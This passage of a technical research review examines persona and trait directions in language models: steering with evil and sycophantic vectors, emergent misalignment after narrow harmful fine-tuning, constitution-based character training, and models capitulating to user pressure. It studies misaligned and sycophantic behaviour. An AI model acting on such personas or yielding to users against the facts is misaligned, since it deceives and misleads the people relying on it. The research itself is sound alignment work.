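OLMo-3's public checkpoints let researchers study post-training one stage at a time. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous behavior at 17 points in pre-training. The earliest usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pre-training. They then used vectors from all these points to steer the model after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimization (DPO) and after reinforcement learning.

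Later vectors generally steered the finished assistant better, but even the earliest ones, with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final pre-training vector, could work. If only the part along the final direction matters, a cosine of 0.3 gives 30% of the intended push, which can still have a visible effect if the steering is strong enough.

The 0.3 figure compares pre-training checkpoints with each other, so it does not show how much post-training changed the directions. The transfer test does not show this either, because it measures a vector's effect, and a vector can keep working after the model's own direction has changed. Extracting the trait directions again after each post-training stage and computing the cosine between each trait's old and new directions would measure the change.

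The vectors' effects changed most at DPO. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the effect for impoliteness and increased it for the other three traits. DPO then reduced the effects of the evil and sycophantic vectors, and reinforcement learning changed little after that. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that impoliteness dropped because supervised fine-tuning used polite example conversations, and that DPO introduced preferences against harmful content.

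They attribute the rise after supervised fine-tuning to vectors being easier to extract from chat models, which is puzzling because all the vectors came from base checkpoints. A change in the test format may also have caused the rise, since the base model continued sentences about a character called Alex, while the post-trained models answered in their own chat format. The comparison between supervised fine-tuning and DPO avoids this problem because both models used the chat format.

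The drop at DPO could reflect a weaker direction or an Assistant that has moved further from the trait. In the example at the start of this section, moving the Assistant by −3 reduced the steering effect from 61 points to 11, although the direction was just as strong. Steering each stage over a range of strengths would help distinguish the two explanations. The researchers also retuned the steering strength for the post-trained models, raising it from 0.5 to 0.55 for the evil vector. A fair comparison of stages should therefore divide each effect by the steering strength used or, better, compare whole curves of effect against steering strength.

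The result is also specific to one training recipe. Each stage of OLMo-3 used a different method and different data, so the drop may come from DPO's data rather than the method. The Apertus-8B chat model showed less suppression overall, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pre-training had almost no effect on it.

### Does narrow fine-tuning use one shared persona direction?

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is useful for testing the effects of post-training because researchers can start from one model and change only the data or the method. Two studies from July 2026 examined whether models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets use the same persona direction, and reached different answers.

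Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied Qwen2.5 models, mainly with 32 billion parameters. Their persona direction $\hat P$ is the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. They measured how far training had moved a model along it by

$$\cos(\Delta,\hat P),\qquad \Delta=\bar h_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\bar h_{\text{parent}},$$

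with both averages taken over the same texts.

Two models with the same parent and the same training data can move in opposite directions along a persona axis if they are trained by different methods. Some models were trained on insecure code with LoRA, which restricts the change in the weights to a small number of dimensions, called its rank. Training with rank 1 gave a cosine of +0.17 and made 10.4% of answers broadly misaligned. With rank 64, the figures were +0.05 and 1.3%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights on the same data gave −0.10 and 0.3%.

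Even a cosine of +0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the movement's squared length. Much of the rest was a general drift back toward the base model. Drake and Eberstadt's chat models had nearly the same cosine with this drift whether they were trained on insecure or secure code. Researchers studying character training therefore need a control model trained in the same way on neutral data, or they may mistake the general effects of fine-tuning for a change in character.

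The researchers then compared persona directions from four datasets: insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice. Before comparing them, they whitened the activation space, which rescales it so that directions of large general variation no longer dominate the cosine. For example, $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a raw cosine of 0.98 because the first coordinate is large in both. Dividing that coordinate by 10 gives $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, whose cosine is 0.

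The code and medical-advice directions had a whitened cosine of 0.27, and the other five pairs had cosines between 0.03 and 0.12. For comparison, cosines between code directions from separate training runs were 0.75 to 0.84. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the persona is a partly shared set of directions rather than a single axis. A causal test supports this. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from about 21% to 10%, while removing the code direction did not reduce them.

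Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found much more sharing in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Before any fine-tuning, the model read identical answers after one prompt that described the speaker as reckless and another that described the speaker as cautious. The differences in activation gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four domains. If the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning two such subspaces, their overlap is

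$$\frac{1}{4}\|U^\top V\|_F^2 .$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and averages 0.00078 for random ones. Between domains, it averaged 0.513, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.72.

Nadaf also compared how training shifted the activations of three published models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The shifts pointed in similar directions, scoring 0.90 on a measure of directional similarity, compared with 0.11 for random updates. Removing the shared subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0, while removing a random subspace left it at 27.5%. But removing the shared subspace also eliminated the narrow behavior the training was meant to teach, so it may have removed more than a misaligned persona.

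Several differences in method could explain the disagreement:

- **Metric:** whitening lowered the cosine between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04 in Drake and Eberstadt's study. Nadaf's overlap figures appear to use the unwhitened space.
- **Object:** two domains can share a four-dimensional subspace while their main directions within it differ.
- **Contrast:** Nadaf's prompts describe a reckless or cautious speaker in every domain, which favors a shared result. Drake and Eberstadt used answers from models that had learned to misbehave from different data.
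- **Baseline:** random updates do not show how much of the 0.90 comes from general effects of fine-tuning. Models trained on good advice would be a better baseline.

The studies agree that different kinds of harmful training use related directions that exist before the fine-tuning, but they disagree on how closely related those directions are. Applying both sets of measures to the same fine-tuned models would show how much of this disagreement remains.

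The choice of metric also affects how stable a direction appears during ordinary post-training. Drake and Eberstadt found that the misalignment directions from the base and chat models had a raw cosine of about 0.80 but a whitened cosine of about 0.31. The high raw cosines between Gemma's base and chat versions might also fall after whitening.

### Training a character from a constitution

Character training changes a model's character deliberately, whereas in emergent misalignment the change is a side effect. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving, sycophantic and misaligned ones, into the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. They released all the resulting models.

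Each persona starts from a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Training then has two stages:

1. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers questions with the constitution in its prompt, while the model in training answers them without it. DPO teaches the model to prefer the first kind of answer.
2. The trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself. Supervised fine-tuning on this text reinforces the persona.

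To measure the result, Maiya and colleagues repeatedly told each model to pick one of two traits and adopt it without saying which. A judge inferred each choice from the model's answer, and the researchers used these choices to rank about 150 traits for each model. The average correlation between the rankings of models built on different starting models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after.

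The same constitution therefore made different models behave more alike. This finding is about behavior, and the method may exaggerate the effect. GLM 4.5 Air supplied the example answers and judged the results, so some of the convergence may reflect GLM's style or how it interprets each trait.

### Separating the constitution from the starting model

Maiya and colleagues trained three starting models on each of 11 constitutions, producing 33 trained models. Comparing the models trained from one starting model shows what different constitutions do to it, and these models all share the same coordinates. Comparing the models trained on one constitution shows whether different starting models respond to it in the same way. Maiya and colleagues made both comparisons on behavior, and their released models would allow the same comparisons on activations.

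For each trained model, researchers could first measure how far the default Assistant moved along a trait:

$$m_{bc}=\frac{(\bar h_{bc}-\bar h_{b0})\cdot v_b}{\|v_b\|^2}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting model, $c$ is the constitution, $\bar h_{b0}$ is the default activation before character training, and $v_b$ is the starting model's difference in means for the trait. A value of 1 means that the Assistant moved as far as the distance between the mean activations for answers that show the trait and answers that show its opposite. Because each calculation stays within one model, the results can be compared across models that share no coordinates.

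The 33 values for a trait can then be split into parts:

$$m_{bc}=\mu+\alpha_b+\beta_c+\gamma_{bc}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_b$ is the effect of the starting model, and $\beta_c$ is the effect of the constitution. The remaining term, $\gamma_{bc}$, is how much a constitution's effect on one model differs from its effect on the others. If the constitution largely determines the new position, $\beta_c$ will account for most of the variation. A large $\gamma_{bc}$ would mean that the same constitution moves different models by different amounts, even if they end up behaving alike.

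A second analysis doesn't require a list of traits. Each starting model has 11 movement vectors, $\bar h_{bc}-\bar h_{b0}$, one for each constitution. Researchers can subtract the average of these vectors to remove the general effect of training, compute the 55 pairwise cosines, and use RSA to compare the cosines across starting models. A high correlation would mean that the similarities between constitutions follow a similar pattern in every model. Shuffling the constitution labels gives the null baseline.

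Besides movement, the two other possible changes are turns in a trait's direction and changes in its strength. To detect turns, researchers would extract each trait's direction again from the trained models, using the same text, and compute its cosine with the original direction. To detect changes in strength, they would steer all the models at a range of steering strengths.

The design needs repeated training runs because, with only one model for each combination, $\gamma_{bc}$ mixes real interactions with random variation from a single run. Measuring more text would not separate the two. In Drake and Eberstadt's study, directions from two halves of the same data agreed at about 0.98, but directions from separate training runs agreed at only 0.75 to 0.84.

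Comparing the released models also can't separate the effects of pre-training from those of earlier post-training, because all three starting points were already chat models from different companies. Applying the constitutions to their base models would help. All 33 models were trained with LoRA, so the results might not hold for full fine-tuning, which reversed the movement along the persona axis in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment.

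### What outsiders cannot measure in proprietary models

Outsiders can't apply any of these three measurements to a model they can reach only through a company's interface, because extracting a trait direction, locating the default Assistant and steering the model all require access to activations. They can run a behavioral test such as the trait rankings, but it shows only the combined result of all the changes.

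Researchers could not tell from the released model's activations alone what character training had changed. They would also need the checkpoint from just before character training, and preferably a control model trained on neutral data. According to Maiya and colleagues, Anthropic's character training uses Constitutional AI and OpenAI trains its models to follow a document called the Model Spec, but neither company discloses its full method. Outsiders therefore cannot change the constitution while keeping the method fixed.

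Companies can make these measurements on their own models. Jeong describes a 2026 study in which Anthropic identified 171 emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Open models give outsiders only part of this access. For example, only one of the three chat models in *The Assistant Axis*, Gemma, had a matching public base model. Lu and colleagues did not test frontier, reasoning or mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), so it is uncertain whether the most widely used assistants have the same structure.

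## Why similar behavior does not show similar representation, and the reverse

Two models can behave alike while representing a trait differently, or the reverse. Some evidence exists for all four combinations of similar or different behavior and similar or different representation, but it is uneven and comes mostly from variants of a single model.

| | Similar representation | Different representation |
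|---|---|---|
| **Similar behavior** | Misaligned fine-tunes of one Qwen model that share a direction | Misaligned fine-tunes of one Olmo model that do not |
| **Different behavior** | A default Assistant and an evil persona that share a preference direction | Qwen and Llama on Chinese politics |

The Qwen fine-tunes come from a 2025 study by Soligo and colleagues, which Nadaf summarizes. Removing one direction from a misaligned model's activations cut its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from models trained on other harmful data cut theirs by 90% and 78%. All of these models started from the same checkpoint, so the result provides little evidence about models with separate pre-training.

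The best candidate for a difference in both behavior and representation is the crosscoder feature that Jiralerspong and Bricken found for the Chinese Communist Party's positions. It changed Qwen's answers but had almost no effect in Llama after conversion. The other two combinations, where only behavior or only representation differs, are more troublesome because inferring one from the other leads to the wrong conclusion.

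### Similar representations, different behavior

Jeong compared the behavior and emotion representations of Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. In each scenario, the model answered a factual question correctly, and a simulated user then insisted on a wrong answer for five turns. Qwen yielded in eight of ten scenarios and Llama in two. Llama was also better at following formatting instructions, such as answering in exactly three sentences (0.85 against 0.61). Yet the two models' cosine similarities among 21 emotions correlated at 0.81, about average for the study. Jeong concludes that the difference in compliance arises downstream of the emotion representation.

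The data support only the weaker claim that emotion geometry did not reveal this difference in behavior. Giving in to a user could depend on directions for deference or confidence rather than emotions, and Jeong did not extract those. Even those directions could have the same cosines in both models while the default Assistants are at different points along them.

The test was also unlikely to find a link, because every pair of models in the main comparison had a high correlation. Jeong also compared behavior with geometry for only one pair, chosen for its contrast.

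Usama and Chang (2026) claim more broadly, in *Convergence Without Understanding*, that language models agree on representations but disagree on reasoning. They ran 800 problems in math, science and common sense through 14 models, plus two larger ones to check the effect of scale. The average CKA between models was 0.875 in layers before a "decision" point and 0.274 after it.

This is weaker evidence for the combination than it seems. Low CKA in late layers is itself a difference in representation. The decision point is the first layer where a probe predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly, but the model's answer may be determined at a different layer. A separate analysis gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. Untrained models also had a higher CKA (0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high CKA may not reflect anything the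 models learned.

CKA was higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906). This difference may not mean much, because the sizes of the two groups varied between model pairs and CKA is sensitive to the number of items. Even so, high CKA did not guarantee matching answers.

The clearest case involves two personas inside one model, whose representations can be compared without alignment. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks. They fitted a utility score to each task and trained a probe to predict the scores from the default Assistant's activations. They then prompted the model to play an evil persona, whose utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.15.

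The probe correlated with the evil persona's utilities at +0.24, whereas a probe that only predicted the Assistant's tastes should have correlated negatively with them. Steering also worked across personas. Adding the direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas.

The direction seems to represent something like "worth choosing", and the persona determines which tasks it applies to. A correlation of 0.24 is low, so the direction leaves much of the evil persona's preferences unexplained. Still, this shows how two systems could share a direction and have opposite characters.

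Steering along the preference direction made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the Assistant was. So if a direction taken from one model and applied to another changes the two models' behavior differently, the cause may be their defaults rather than the direction.

### Similar behavior, different directions

The Olmo case in the table comes from *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), in which one copy of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct was trained on insecure code and another on bad medical advice. In the medical model, removing its own misalignment direction reduced misaligned answers, but removing the code model's direction increased them. The code direction may contain something about code, since the datasets also differ in format and switching between coding and advice formats changed misalignment rates considerably in the study.

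Measured similarity can also depend on which part of the model one compares. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced misalignment directions in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to individual attention heads. All three fine-tunes shared three of their five highest-ranked heads. The study treats a head's location and its effect on behavior as separate questions, since the same head could affect behavior differently in each model.

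Different vectors can also have similar effects within a single model. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) built a sycophancy vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They compared it with vectors for three critical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) from the role library that Lu and colleagues released. They measured how strongly a model preferred the answer that matched the user's stated opinion on a philosophical question.

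On average, the role vectors reduced sycophancy 68% as much as the sycophancy vector did in Gemma 2 27B and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B, although none had an absolute cosine above 0.17 with that vector. Because the researchers used unit vectors at equal strengths, this overlap could account for at most 17% of the sycophancy vector's effect if effects add linearly. In Gemma, the critical roles' cosines with the pro-sycophancy direction were zero or positive, so the reduction must have come from the rest of each role vector.

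Comparison with random vectors makes the Gemma result more convincing than the Qwen one. In Gemma, random vectors barely changed sycophancy, and the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Qwen, the roles' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond it, and the average random vector had between a third and almost half the effect of each role. Even in Gemma, the vectors might feed into the same mechanism at a later layer, as Kelkar and colleagues acknowledge.

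### Does a steering effect identify a direction?

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it cannot. For a small steering strength $\alpha$, the output scores $o$ change approximately linearly:

$$o(h+\alpha v)\approx o(h)+\alpha Jv .$$

The Jacobian $J$ has one row per token in the vocabulary and one column per coordinate of the residual stream. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$, then

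$$J(v+v_0)=Jv,$$

so $v$ and $v+v_0$ steer identically. The set of all such $v_0$ is the null space of $J$. Adding any multiple of $v_0$ also works, which gives infinitely many vectors with one effect.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that some nonzero $v_0$ satisfies $Jv_0=0$, and there may not be one. A vocabulary has far more tokens than the residual stream has coordinates, so $J$ can have full rank, in which case only the zero vector satisfies the equation. $J$ also changes with the prompt, so the same $v_0$ would have to satisfy the equation for every prompt. And a vector that doesn't change the next token's scores can still affect later tokens through attention.

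Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts. They count 57 to 63 important dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and treat the rest as inert. But changes along dimensions where activations rarely vary could still affect the output. If they used one activation per prompt, the activations could vary along at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of the space would look inert in any model of this width. They acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian.

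A weaker version of the argument is still plausible. Many directions may have little effect on a given trait, in which case adding them to a vector would barely change how it steers. The experiments test this version in two ways.

In one experiment, the researchers added random vectors at right angles to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness. They compared trait scores with and without the addition using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. With ten random vectors per trait, the average $d$ was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. They treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

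However, adding a random vector also shifted the output scores, by 54 to 84% as much as steering did in Llama and by 85 to 105% as much in Qwen. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize that this shift was smaller than the difference between steering with $v$ and steering with a random vector $r$ of equal length. But even if the output responded equally to every direction, the shift would be only about $1/\sqrt2\approx0.71$ times that difference, because $v-r$ is about $\sqrt2$ times as long as either vector. In Qwen the five ratios were 0.67 to 0.73.

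In the other test, they compared each difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but $d$ never exceeded about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and $d$ was 0.19, and they describe these two vectors as nearly opposite but equivalent in effect.

A small $d$ between two vectors does not show that either one changed the model's behavior. If the unsteered score is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.2, steered scores of 0.52 and 0.51 give a $d$ of 0.05, and so do scores of 0.80 and 0.79. Venkatesh and Kurapath say that their vectors reliably shift behavior, but their tables give only differences between vectors, not the change from the unsteered baseline.

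The sentiment result would be strange if steering had worked well. Call the difference-in-means vector $v_1$, and write the other as

$$v_2=-0.54\,v_1+0.84\,u,$$

where $u$ is at right angles to $v_1$ and all three have unit length. If effects add linearly, $v_2$ can match $v_1$ only if $u$ is about 1.8 times as effective as $v_1$. It is simpler to suppose that neither vector moved sentiment much. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the cosine could just as well have been +0.54.

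Kelkar and colleagues report steering effects in Gemma relative to both an unsteered baseline and random vectors, so their result is better evidence that more than one vector can produce the same effect.

This kind of non-uniqueness is different from poor reproducibility. A difference in means is a defined quantity, and with enough text, repeated extractions give nearly the same vector. But other vectors can have the same effect, so researchers cannot tell from the effect alone which vector the model itself uses.

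*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared steering vectors from 36 datasets of prompt pairs. Vectors steered better when the activation differences for the individual pairs used to extract them pointed in similar directions.

### Similar outputs can hide different activations

The same problem arises without any steering, and here there are theorems. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study models that compute the probability of a word $y$ after text $x$ as

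$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}} ,$$

where $f(x)$ is the final activation and $g(y)$ is the word's output vector. Language models have this form at their last layer.

If two such models assign exactly the same probabilities to every text, an invertible linear map connects their final activations, provided that the activations and word vectors span the whole space. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this is not guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly the same. For any positive KL divergence, however small, some pairs of models diverge by less than that, yet no linear map comes close to aligning their activations.

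The proof rearranges the word vectors. In a two-dimensional illustration, model A's vectors for "great", "good", "awful" and "bad" point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Model B swaps "good" and "awful". In both models, the activation for a text has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector for the correct next word. No linear map can turn A's activations into B's, because the activations for "great" and "awful" are opposites in A but at right angles in B.

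| Length of the word vectors | Probability of the right word, both models | KL divergence | Squared logit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.033 | 50 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 200 |

As the word vectors get longer, both models assign nearly all their probability to the same word and the KL divergence falls almost to zero, but their activations are still arranged differently. This difference shows up only in the models' scores for words they almost never output.

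The last column includes those words. Logits are the scores $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ before the model turns them into probabilities, and the logit distance adds up the squared differences in these scores between two models. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) proves that a small enough logit distance does guarantee that the models' final activations are close to linearly related.

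KL divergence also limits the logit distance if every word has at least some minimum probability $\tau$, but the limit is too loose to be useful:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\le\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,d_{\text{KL}} .$$

With 50,000 words, $\tau$ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

The problem occurs in trained networks as well as in constructed examples. Nielsen and colleagues found image classifiers with similarly good performance but dissimilar representations. They also trained student networks to imitate a teacher network. A student trained with KL divergence lost much of the linear structure that let probes detect concepts in the teacher, while one trained to match the teacher's logits kept more of it. In synthetic tests, wider networks had more similar representations, so large language models may be less affected.

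The theorems cover only the last layer of models with equal width and the same vocabulary, so they don't directly describe trait directions in the middle layers of Qwen and Llama. If anything, matching outputs constrain middle layers less, because later layers can compensate for differences between them. Trait scores are also much cruder than next-token probabilities, so matching scores are even weaker evidence of similar representations.

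### Matching labels in a 53-trait audit

Zeng and colleagues compared the behavior of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b on 53 traits. A judge model scored each trait from 0 to 100, with and without steering. A trait was "natural" if it averaged at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 points with it. It was "steerable" if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10. Most of the rest were "intractable".

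| Group of traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (17) | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic (19) | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4 |
| Elementary teaching (8) | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic (9) | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

For clinician traits, the two models' maps are nearly identical. The same six traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, are natural in both, and the models differ only in which trait is intractable. Labels match for 15 of the 17 traits, compared with about 8 expected if the same labels were assigned at random. The generic traits, such as sarcasm and optimism, differ much more. The generic row for gpt-oss-20b leaves out "evil" because extraction failed for that trait.

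Two models could both be labeled "steerable" for a trait even if their vectors point in unrelated directions. Zeng and colleagues derived each model's vector from its own answers and never compared the vectors between models. They also didn't use random-vector controls, so some of the gain may not be specific to the trait. The labels don't reflect the size of the gain, which averaged 18.4 points on clinician traits in Qwen3-8B and 11.6 in gpt-oss-20b.

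A shared training goal can explain much of the agreement. A psychologist who had not seen the results rated seven clinician traits as desirable, including all six natural ones. Training models to be helpful and considerate would produce this pattern whether or not the models represent empathy in the same way.

The different labels for generic traits don't show that the models represent those traits with different directions either. If one default Assistant scores 75 for optimism and another scores 40, optimism may be labeled natural in the first model and steerable in the second, even if both represent it identically.

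### A behavior without a usable direction

Some behaviors may not have a single direction to compare. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions and then challenged their answers once. Qwen switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 41.8% of cases and Llama in 43.1%.

The models behaved differently despite these similar totals. Qwen changed its answer more often after "Are you sure?" than after an emotional appeal (49.7% against 37.7%), while Llama did the reverse (37.8% against 52.4%). The same Qwen model gave in to pressure in 80% of Jeong's scenarios, where the pressure lasted five turns. How similar two models look therefore depends on the kind of pressure the test applies.

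The researchers then looked for a direction that separates activations just before the model gives in from those just before it holds firm. They compared cases within the same question to control for topic.

| Test | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the data used to find the direction | 0.81 (pilot) | 0.71 |
| AUROC on new questions | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.57 | 0.58 |
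| Minimum set in advance for a usable direction | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AUROC for whether the user pushed back at all | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The high scores in the first row came from overfitting. The Qwen pilot had about 1,500 coordinates and only 52 cases, so a difference in means can separate almost any labeling of the data it was computed from. Comparing two such directions between models would mostly measure noise, even though each direction appeared to work.

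The negative result applies to one token position in two very small models. The study had only 40 to 48 matched questions per model, so it could also have missed a real direction by estimating it poorly. The last row shows that the method can find a strong signal, but the presence of pushback is much easier to detect than its effect, partly because pushback makes the prompt longer.

This does not contradict the sycophancy vectors that other studies extracted by prompting, either. A model may have a direction that causes flattery when researchers add it, while something else determines whether the model gives in without that intervention.

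### How judges and trait names create agreement

Two models can appear to behave alike because of a scoring error that affects both. Aamir and Bin Adil's first scoring program searched the judge's verdict for the word "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT", so it counted wrong answers as correct. It gave a small Qwen model 100% accuracy on trivia and would have given any other model the same score.

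Subtler errors can affect one model more than the other. Another scoring method, tried in the same study, checked whether the correct answer appeared anywhere in a reply. It missed replies that gave in but still mentioned the correct answer, such as "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", where Mars was correct. As a result, it underestimated how often models gave in by about 18 percentage points for Qwen and 24 for Llama. Llama abandoned correct answers more often overall, counting cases where it settled on no new answer, so its larger error would have hidden much of the gap between the two models.

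Using a language model as the judge avoids this problem but can introduce a shared bias. In Zeng and colleagues' audit, gpt-oss-20b judged both models, one of which was itself. A second judge from another model family would help, as would a sample of human ratings for each model, because a judge may be less accurate on one model's style than on another's.

The same trait name can also cover different behaviors. Kelkar and colleagues tested sycophancy as agreeing with a user's philosophical opinion, while Aamir and Bin Adil tested it as abandoning a correct fact. Even on a single test, two models could get the same score, one by flattering the user and the other by giving in to pressure. Reporting these behaviors separately would show the difference.

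Directions with the same name in two models are not necessarily similar. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering toward the roles Scientist and Contrarian, but in Qwen they had to steer away from the same roles.

Shared text can inflate the measured similarity between representations. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gave a model the same social situations under prompts for three kinds of sycophancy. Activations for different kinds in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, because the situation accounted for most of each activation. The study therefore subtracted the activation for a neutral version of the same situation before comparing the three kinds.

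### Tests that link geometry to behavior

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) precisely defines both kinds of similarity. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if each contains all the information about the answer that the other does. They are representationally similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. Representational similarity implies functional similarity, but the reverse isn't true, because models can discard different details that the task doesn't need.

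Functional similarity in this sense concerns what an ideal reader could extract from the activations, so models with similar representations can still behave differently. For example, a blunt model and a flattering one may both represent that the user is wrong, even if only the blunt model's output mentions it.

Their practical test is to stitch the models together in both directions. Let $h_A$ and $h_B$ be the parts of each model that produce an answer from its activations, $s_{AB}$ and $s_{BA}$ the maps between the models, and $\mathcal A$ the accuracy. The score is

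$$\min\left(\frac{\mathcal A(h_B\circ s_{AB})}{\mathcal A(h_B)},\ \frac{\mathcal A(h_A\circ s_{BA})}{\mathcal A(h_A)}\right).$$

If B keeps 95% of its accuracy with A's activations but A keeps only 60% with B's, the score is 0.60. Testing only B with A's activations would have missed that B's activations lack something A needs.

For a persona trait, researchers could start with behavior that a model shows without being prompted to. They would train a probe to predict when model A gives in to users, then check it on new questions. If the probe still works, they would transfer it to model B and test whether it also predicts when B gives in.

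Adding A's sycophancy direction to B tests whether the direction can produce sycophancy there, while removing it tests whether B's unsteered sycophancy depends on it. Removal needs the same controls as steering with a carried direction. The Olmo models failed a test of this kind even though they shared a starting checkpoint.

Such tests should average over many prompts, because geometry may not predict individual cases. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compared pairs of test samples by the direction in which a concept changed their activations. Samples with similar directions did not respond at more similar steering strengths (correlation −0.03).

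With enough models, researchers could test whether geometry predicts behavior in general by correlating the gap in sycophancy between each pair of models with the difference in their representations. As in RSA, the pairs would not be independent, so researchers should build the null baseline by shuffling the behavioral scores across models. Repeating the analysis with each default Assistant's position along the sycophancy direction would show whether behavior follows the arrangement of the traits or the Assistant's place among them.
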